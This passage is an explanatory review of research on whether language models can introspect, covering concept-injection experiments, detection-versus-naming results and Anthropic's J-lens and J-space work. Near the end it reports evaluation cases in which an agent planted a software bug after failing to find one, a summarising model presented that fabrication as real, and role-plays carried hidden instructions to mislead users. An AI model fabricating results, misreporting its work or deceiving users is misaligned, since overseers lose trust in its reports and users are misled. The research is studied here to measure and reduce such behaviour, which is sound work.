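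In the later version, the preferences had moved to earlier layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer, this version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the first version did. They suggest that the layers that put information into words can use a preference only if an earlier layer supplies it. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, support this. It could not report its decision weights accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

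They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same character's choices. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its decision weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of a small adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

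This is evidence against the simplest kind of bypassing, in which the preference and its description are stored separately. It is not conclusive, because all the accurate models started from the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, and the two versions may differ in other ways. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose true reports don't come from the preference they describe.

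A shared store also doesn't show that the model reads a present state when it reports. The model could use the same stored preference both to choose and to report. The models received the report question in a separate conversation and never stated a choice there, so they may not have been weighing the options when they answered. To find out, researchers could locate the activation through which ceiling height affects Macbeth's choice, change it while the model is answering the report question, and see whether the reported weight for ceiling height changes while the other four stay the same.

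## Concepts injected into a model's activations

When models reported the decision weights they had learned in training, nobody knew which activations the reports depended on. Researchers can avoid that problem by creating the internal state themselves. For example, they can add the concept vector for "bread" to a model's activations while using a prompt that gives no hint of bread. If the model reliably reports the concept, it must be drawing on its activations.

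It may still have little access to the concept. The model might register only that something has disturbed its processing, and then guess what.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. To make a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation a just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt about other words:

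v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts have in common. Lindsey then injected the vector at the same layer.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. They started the injection just before this question and continued it while the model wrote its answer.

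Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. At the best setting, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the layers, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models, the versions that Anthropic released, reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

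Most trials failed. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, and strong ones made the model write about the concept instead of answering. When injected with "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In one trial with "ocean", the model's report was wrong even though the vector had clearly affected the output: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

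Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but the same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The second was that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought gives it an opportunity to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

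Explaining the set-up mattered much more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey proposes that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

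- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state were different.
- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the network, so the model does not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love", and does not simply turn the state into words.

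The experiment tests the first three fairly directly. The researcher knows what the correct report is, can compare runs with and without the injection, and can reject answers in which the model mentions the concept before reporting an injected thought. In one rejected answer, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters for no reason, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters, which it could have inferred from its own earlier text.

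Lindsey tests the fourth criterion only indirectly. If researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" as usual and add "love" because the stimulation made that word likely. It is harder for the model to report in this way whether a concept was injected, because "love" doesn't answer that question, and something in the network must lead from the "love" vector to "yes". For this reason, Morris and Plunkett regard detection as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

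Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence than detecting one, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any sentence. A model that has already claimed to detect a thought may therefore name the concept correctly without having identified anything. Lindsey's 20% figure combines detection and naming, which later studies separated.

### Detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept

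Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others, and scored detection and naming separately. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. Llama detected up to 31.7% and correctly named at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but only 30 such trials were run for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

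When Qwen named a wrong concept, it usually chose "apple" (3,542 of 4,733 times, or 74.8%). This looks like a default, since Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, but Llama almost never gives it when asked to name a word, and Lederman and Mahowald cannot explain why it does here. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

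Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models register that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Their scoring exaggerates how often the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. The grading model was instructed to mark a guess wrong only if it had no connection to that concept, so the wrong guesses were unrelated largely by definition. The number of "apple" guesses is more convincing, because a model with good access to the content would not give the same answer thousands of times. The lenient scoring also means that the low naming rates are, if anything, too high.

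In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald *primed* the models with the answer by changing the model's reply to the researcher's explanation from "Ok." to the injected concept, such as "Bread." The models never reported an injection after this odd reply when there was none, so they were not just reacting to strange text. When a concept was injected, priming improved naming more than detection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection, and Llama's were 9.3 and 7.8.

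This shows that naming and detection can change by different amounts, but it is weak evidence that the models lacked information about the content. If a model weakly represented "bread", seeing the word could help it give the right answer, just as a hint helps someone who has a word on the tip of their tongue.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in layers 50 to 90. Much of the apparent success at naming concepts in those layers came from the vector still acting on the words as Qwen wrote them. Mentions of the right concept did not drop significantly for layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where detection was highest. Injection in those layers had evidently left something in the network that could still lead to the right word after the injection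 stopped.

Right guesses also came later than wrong ones, which appeared about 12 words into the answer. Right guesses appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. This is consistent with the model giving its default guess unless the vector's influence becomes strong enough to displace it.

### Whether an injection only weakens "no"

Detecting an injection without identifying its content would still be a real ability, but the models might answer "yes" without detecting anything. To test whether injections make "yes" answers more likely in general, Lederman and Mahowald asked both models 20 plain questions during injections, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Of the questions each model normally answered "no", only one showed a marked rise in "yes" answers. For Qwen, it was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which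 it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

Qwen made more false claims when the question more closely resembled the original. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they would give it the sensation of having hands on half of the trials. At one setting, with only a concept vector injected, Qwen claimed to feel its hands 29% of the time. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time. Both rates were below the rate at which it reported thoughts injected into itself at that layer, so the format of the question explains some of the reports but not all of them.

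They also showed the models a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that one. The models could not have worked out the answer from the conversation. At many layers, an injection made the models say "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves, so their self-reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the remaining layers, where the two rates differed, showed direct access. But the question about the other model was much longer than the question about Qwen. When they gave Qwen an equally long question about itself, the early layers' advantage disappeared. When they shortened the question about another model, its "yes" rate rose a lot, though it often stayed below the rate for the short question about Qwen. They are now less confident in direct access.

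For a small model, the simpler explanation seems sufficient. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, studied Llama 3.1 8B using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each question, they measured

shift = (logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") with the injection − (the same difference) without it.

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift for "Did you detect an injected thought?" correlated at 0.999 with the shift for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and the two differed by an average of 0.006.

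Counting answers, as Lindsey did, can miss such an effect. A shift of 4 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 55. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, as they might for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises only to about 0.5%. If they start at 1 to 20, as they might for the question about injected thoughts, it rises to 73%. The same disturbance could therefore change the answer about injected thoughts without changing the answer about the Earth.

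*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, makes this argument and reports tests on 14 open models. Injections tended to weaken strong preferences for either "yes" or "no", so the answer to "Is the Earth round?" often moved towards "no". Averaged over the models, an injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions. But the models differed widely. Compared with answers to factual questions, the answer to the question about injected thoughts shifted 4.14 logits more in one model and 2.83 less in another, so a general weakening of preferences does not fully explain either result.

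The post's most relevant test for content compared matched and mismatched concepts. The mismatched trials injected one concept, such as "oceans", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "masquerades". If the models had access to the content, they should have moved further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. The test covered seven layers and five injection strengths, so an effect limited to a few of those settings could be hard to detect. Still, it is better evidence than the apples, because it doesn't depend on a grader or on what a model says by default.

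### A prompt that makes the model's state unusual

An injection also makes a model's internal state unusual, so in Lindsey's design "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a prompt that produces an unusual state without an injection. The prompt instructs the model in about twenty ways to be obsessed with a concept, for example by saying that the concept is life and that every response must mention it.

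The models first had to choose between two answers: the researcher had injected a thought or had not. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections with few false alarms, but also reported the strange prompt as an injection. The results for three other models show how much the pattern varies. The table gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injection:

| Model | Neither | Injection | Strange prompt |
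|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the strange prompt as after a real injection. But with only two answers available, it had no way to report that the prompt was manipulating it, and "injected" may have seemed the closer of the two. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer for prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

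| What happened | "Neither" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Strange prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed injected concepts to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With different wording, its answers were near chance. The researchers conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities.

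The results in the table are less negative than that. The model answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a strange prompt, although Singh and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength that gave the most correct answers. It also failed to recognise most of the strange prompts, even though it could have done so by reading them. Part of the failure therefore comes from how the model read the prompt or understood the task, and is little evidence about whether it can detect an injection.

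### States about other states

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense needs a *second-order* state, one that is about another of the model's states. An example is a state that stands for "my processing of this sentence is abnormal", as opposed to a first-order state that stands for bread. Telling injections from strange prompts, even perfectly, would not meet this standard. Nor is it enough for one state to depend on another, because every layer of a network computes with the results of earlier layers. A model reads its own activations to judge whether a review is positive, for example, but nobody would call this introspection.

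Philosophers disagree about whether self-knowledge requires such states. David Armstrong and William Lycan compare introspection to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind's first-order states. David Rosenthal's account centres on having a thought about the state, and Lindsey's fourth criterion draws on this idea. Peter Carruthers argues instead that people work out their own states by the same kind of inference they use for other people's. According to Alex Byrne, people often look outwards. To find out whether they believe it will rain, for example, they consider whether it will rain.

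Concept injection is a poor test of the last two theories, because a model would not discover an injected "bread" vector by considering the world, and Lindsey's internality criterion excludes inferences from the model's own output. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of the first kind, that a model can inspect its own states, but accept that self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve.

They illustrate the gap with a simple mechanism. Suppose that injections increase the length of activation vectors, and that a feature of the network makes "my activations were altered" more likely whenever an activation vector exceeds some length. The reports could be accurate and grounded, but the feature might represent the model's states no more than a bimetallic strip represents the temperature that bends it.

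Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a second-order reading more plausible. A state that represents abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality. The model should also use that state for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Finally, researchers should apply the red cube method to the state, separating the proposed content from the cue by testing injections that leave the activation's length unchanged and long activations that no injection produced.

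By Harding's criteria, the length feature could already represent something about the model's processing, because it carries information, the model uses it to answer, and it could be wrong. It would remain unclear whether the feature represents length or injection until someone separated the two. Singh and colleagues' standard is harder to meet because it also requires the state to play the role of a monitor, which depends on how the rest of the network uses the state.

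### Features that suppress a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. To identify features, they used a more readable substitute for parts of the network, as Anthropic's researchers did in the addition study.

They found two kinds of feature that matter for detection. *Gate features*, mostly in layers 45 to 61, make the model answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers*, most common just after the injected layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

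To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the gate features to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. So most detection depends on the gates, and their values alone are enough to produce some reports of an injection.

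Naming depends on the gates much less than detection does. Macar and colleagues measured naming by starting the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and letting the model complete the sentence. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved as injections moved towards the last layers. These results add evidence from inside a network for Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection and naming.

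It also shows more precisely where information about the concept is lost. Some evidence carriers respond to many concepts, while others are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". They all act on the same set of gates, and whether the concept was granite or bread can't be identified from a suppressed gate. The final "yes" therefore doesn't contain the information about the concept that the detection mechanism started with.

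Macar and colleagues argue against the view that the model detects some vectors simply because they point in a "yes" direction. For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, they injected the difference between the two vectors, then its negative. If a single direction were responsible, the model could detect at most one of the two, but it detected both in 23.3% of the pairs.

That rules out the simplest kind of bias, but injections might still weaken "no" in general. Many of the gates respond to text before or within a negative answer, so they may also support "no" on other questions. Researchers could test this by resetting the gates during questions about penguins or the shape of the Earth. If those answers depended on the same gates, detection would look less like a special ability and more like the weakening that *Introspection or entropy?* describes.

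When asked whether a concept has been injected, models answer "no" by default because of training that comes after they learn to predict text. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with published versions from each training stage, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. The lack of false alarms is therefore partly due to a learned tendency to answer "no".

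The same habit keeps a model from reporting some of the injections it detects. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector throughout raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without any false alarms. A low detection rate in an ordinary model may therefore reflect how it answers such questions as well as what it can detect.

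### Locating an injection among ten words

To avoid the bias they had found towards answering "yes", Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help to answer that question. At the best setting, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time. With ten sentences, its accuracy averaged 16.8% over many settings, compared with 10% for guessing.

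In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of the words or not at all. The models had to answer with the word's label or "none", and only the first token of the answer counted. Across six sets of labels, the models averaged between 44% and 66% correct on trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

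Two controls tested what the models were responding to. In one, Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vector with a random vector of the same length. In the other, they wrote the concept's word in the list and injected nothing. With the labels 0 to 9 in order, the results were:

| Model | Right position, concept vector | Right position, random vector | Right position, written word | False alarms on an unchanged list |
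|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.7% |

When a random vector was injected, the models named a position about as often as they did on an unchanged list. Zou and colleagues infer that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not just to the presence of an injection. This result is good evidence against a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, such as the one Singh and colleagues imagine.

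The comparison with random vectors is weaker evidence about concepts. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, and kept the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary that the models located most accurately. They did not select the random vectors in this way. The models may simply respond to directions that their later layers often use, which include many concept vectors and few random ones. Lindsey's results were similar but less extreme. With random vectors, Opus 4.1 needed a much stronger injection, and even then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The concepts it named followed no clear pattern.

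Detection thus depends on the direction of the injected vector, and in that limited sense on its content. But the models in Zou and colleagues' task never had to name a concept, so a model could locate injections of "bread" and "justice" equally well without being able to tell the two concepts apart.

The injections were also extreme. Zou and colleagues set

h′ = h + α‖h‖v,

where h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its length, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the injection. With α between 3 and 6, they added a vector three to six times as long as the activation itself, in one of the first four layers. These results may not carry over to the smaller changes that occur in ordinary processing.

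### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which read information from selected positions in the text and pass it on. They searched the middle layers for the 32 heads that most affected whether a model reported any position, and called these *gate heads*. One or two heads in a later layer, the *router heads*, mostly determined which position it reported.

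The clearest test of this division combines two runs, for example one with the injection at word 2 and another with it at word 7. The researchers start from a run with no injection, then copy in the gate heads' outputs from the first run and the router heads' outputs from the second. If the gate heads determine only whether the model reports something, and the router heads determine where, the model should answer "7". Over all pairs of positions, the models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

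Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs, by contrast, made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still supplied the injected position. The network could therefore contain information about the injection's location that the model did not report.

Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. This may be because they injected the vector at every position from the question onwards, so it was already present where the model wrote its answer. In Zou and colleagues' task, attention had to carry the information there from one word in a list.

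Zou and colleagues use these results to dispute Singh and colleagues' view that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a report of an internal change counts as introspective access if it is grounded, internal, and not simply a translation of the change into an answer. They argue that the gate heads show that the last condition is met, since information about the position isn't enough to produce a report.

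The first part of the reply is right that Lindsey's definition doesn't require a model to know whether an injection or a prompt made its state unusual. The second part is weaker, because the gate heads show only that the route from the injection to the answer has more than one step. A burglar alarm may need both a signal from a sensor and a switch that arms it, but neither is about the alarm's own state. To show that one of the model's steps is second-order, researchers would need the kinds of evidence that Singh and colleagues list, such as the same heads responding to other kinds of abnormal processing and affecting more than this one answer.

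### Evidence that the concept can reach a report

Despite these failures, models can name injected concepts in some settings. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a vector for an unrelated word into the models' activations at the tokens of a sentence they were reading. All the models could name the word at well above chance when asked what they were thinking about. They could still copy the sentence when asked to do that instead, so the vector had not simply replaced the text.

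Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own. The match between the vector and the word suggests that the vector's content mattered. The model also wasn't given an explanation of injected thoughts that could have prompted its response.

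Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation. According to Lederman and Mahowald, what remained in the network could still distinguish the injected concept from others on a list, but they object that this shows only that the injection had lasting effects. If the concept were bread, for example, the leftover vector would make "bread" more likely on any list, whether or not the model had recognised anything.

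Training can make naming much more reliable. Macar and colleagues cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained a model to detect injections. On concepts not used in training, the model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named the concept in up to 71.2%, with no false alarms. The model may have learned to give whichever word the vector made most likely, which would produce correct names without a second-order state.

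An injected vector may lead a model to name a concept only by making that word more likely. Researchers could test for this by asking questions whose answers the vector doesn't directly favour. After injecting "bread", they could ask whether the injected thought is about something people eat and, in a separate run, whether it is about something people don't eat. A vector that only made "bread" more likely, or that pushed every answer towards "yes", would not lead the model to answer both questions correctly across many concepts.

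## The representations a model is ready to put into words

A vector that makes a word more likely complicates tests of introspection, but it can also be a research tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, either at once or later. They then tested whether the model also uses these directions when it isn't about to say the words. They conclude that the model can report, hold in mind and reason with a small set of representations, while most of its processing takes place outside that set.

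### The Jacobian lens

If a researcher slightly changes an activation, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector, from which the model computes its next token. Attention also carries the effect to later positions. For a small enough change, doubling the change doubles the effect. A grid of numbers called a *Jacobian matrix* can then describe how each number in the activation affects each number in a final vector.

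Gurnee and colleagues use these matrices to construct the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens:

1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian from the activation at layer ℓ and position t to the final vector at position t′, which is the same position or a later one.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts.
3. Multiply any activation from layer ℓ by the average matrix, to estimate its usual effect on the final vector.
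4. Turn the result into a probability for every token, as the model does after its last layer.

In symbols, the average matrix is

J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

and the lens is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here h is an activation, norm rescales it, W_U is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates words the model is ready to say from words that an activation promotes only in a particular context. One prompt might tell the model to answer "yes" if an animal is a spider, and another might tell it to answer "no". Strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes "yes" more likely on the first prompt and less likely on the second, so the two effects roughly cancel. But in many contexts, a model that represents a spider is slightly more likely to mention spiders,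 and that effect remains after averaging.

An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out the matrix and treats each activation as the final vector, which works well only in late layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on the small open model Gemma 3 4B, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word with the J-lens in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared with the logit lens only after layer 26. Neither readout shows that the model uses the concept.

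### The J-space

The J-lens assigns a word direction to every token. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so every activation equals some weighted sum of word directions. A sum that needs only a few directions is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* at a layer as the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most k word directions, with no negative weights. They usually set k to no more than 25, because about 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle layers.

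Any activation is the sum of a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each word direction an activation contains and swap the amounts. Suppose that the directions for "spider" and "ant" are at right angles, and an activation contains 5 units of "spider", 1 of "ant" and 3 of something else. The swap changes (5, 1, 3) to (1, 5, 3). In general,

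h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ(c) holds them in the opposite order. Real word directions are rarely at right angles, and the calculation of c allows for this.

### Exchanging words the model has not said

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

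The method nearly guarantees this, since it selects directions that make words more likely. Questions with an unspoken step are a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps made the answer that fits the new word the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

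Swapping the direction for "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8", directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the spider direction worked only because it contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Arithmetic allows even more specific predictions. As Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contains 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of inserting 63 therefore depended on which intermediate result it replaced, so it wasn't simply pushing the model towards one answer.

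Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. They derived concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations much as Lindsey had done for injections. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and used each part in the swaps:

| Successful swaps | Word directions | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with no change allowed along the concept's word directions |
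|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (new item in the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Question with an unspoken step (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part was far more effective, although it accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. The 0% result is weak evidence. In the last layers, the amount of a word direction in an activation is nearly the same as the word's output score, so holding that amount fixed almost guarantees that the model won't say the word. The 6% result is stronger evidence because the restriction applied to the unspoken step and didn't prevent the model from changing its answer.

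### A partial replication in Qwen

Neel Nanda, who led the study that found "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, repeated several of these experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. Nanda's team computed the lens from only 25 texts, but this should have made little difference, because Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 texts worked almost as well as 1,000.

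Swapping words before a report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Tests in which the unspoken step was in another language or involved a typing error also gave results similar to Anthropic's. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model.

The results were least clear for questions with an unspoken step. Swapping that step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. The France direction might then act as a weaker version of the Paris direction, though the layer comparison counts against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda still finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing, mainly because of Anthropic's more complex examples. In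 one, swapping a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" changed the words before it, so that "coming fight" became "morning light".

### One state, several questions

Brandom's account of concepts suggested changing a model's internal state for "red" to "green" and checking whether all its conclusions about a car changed accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with countries. They gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same change to its internal state each time, from "France" to "China". The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

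They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four kinds of question about each. The swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Countries thus nearly pass the test. For small numbers, the model may compute outside the J-space, or its representations may not match the directions for the number words.

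### Holding a concept in mind

When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" reached the top of the J-lens partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Such words almost never appeared when the prompt mentioned neither the fruit nor the calculation.

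This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly the same effect as telling the model to focus on it. Forbidding the model to think about the concept also made little difference. However, calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level that a mention produced, so instructions have some influence.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was in Python, which made "python" rise sharply in the J-lens. They also trained a probe to distinguish code in the two languages, then removed the probe's J-space part. The instruction barely changed the probe's output, but real Python code changed it by at least three standard deviations. The instruction had added a label to the J-space without making the rest of the network process the code as Python.

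### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model needs the J-space for by removing the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would not simply stop it from answering.

Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging whether sentences were acceptable or positive in tone, or on finding answers in a text. But accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell nearly to zero. Translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets also became much worse, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better if it could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep in the J-space.

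The researchers describe this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But most of the tasks the model could still do require choosing or copying an answer, while many of those it did worse on require composing one. The ablation spared only words likely to come next, so it may have removed words the model was preparing for later in its response. That could explain the poor sonnets, though not the failures on questions with one-word answers.

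### Training a model to voice its principles

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to prepare its words, changing what it would say about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

The researchers let the model begin thousands of tasks, stopped it at random points, and asked it a question, such as whether there were principles it should be considering. The model wrote a reflection on its situation with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in the text. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them, but did not train it on how to continue the task.

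In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise an agent's progress from 27 transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. On a scale where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

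Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more prominent in the J-lens before the model responded. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score on the first test to 0.22, almost cancelling the improvement, but did not change the untrained model's score. On the role-plays, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48, so part of that effect did not depend on the training.

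The first result is good evidence that the new behaviour depended on those word directions. Nanda considers the training a poor test of the wider theory because other theories could also have led to it. Thousands of essays about honesty might make a model more honest wherever they appeared in its training data. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would test whether it matters that the model learned to voice them in that situation.

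### What a method built on words can miss

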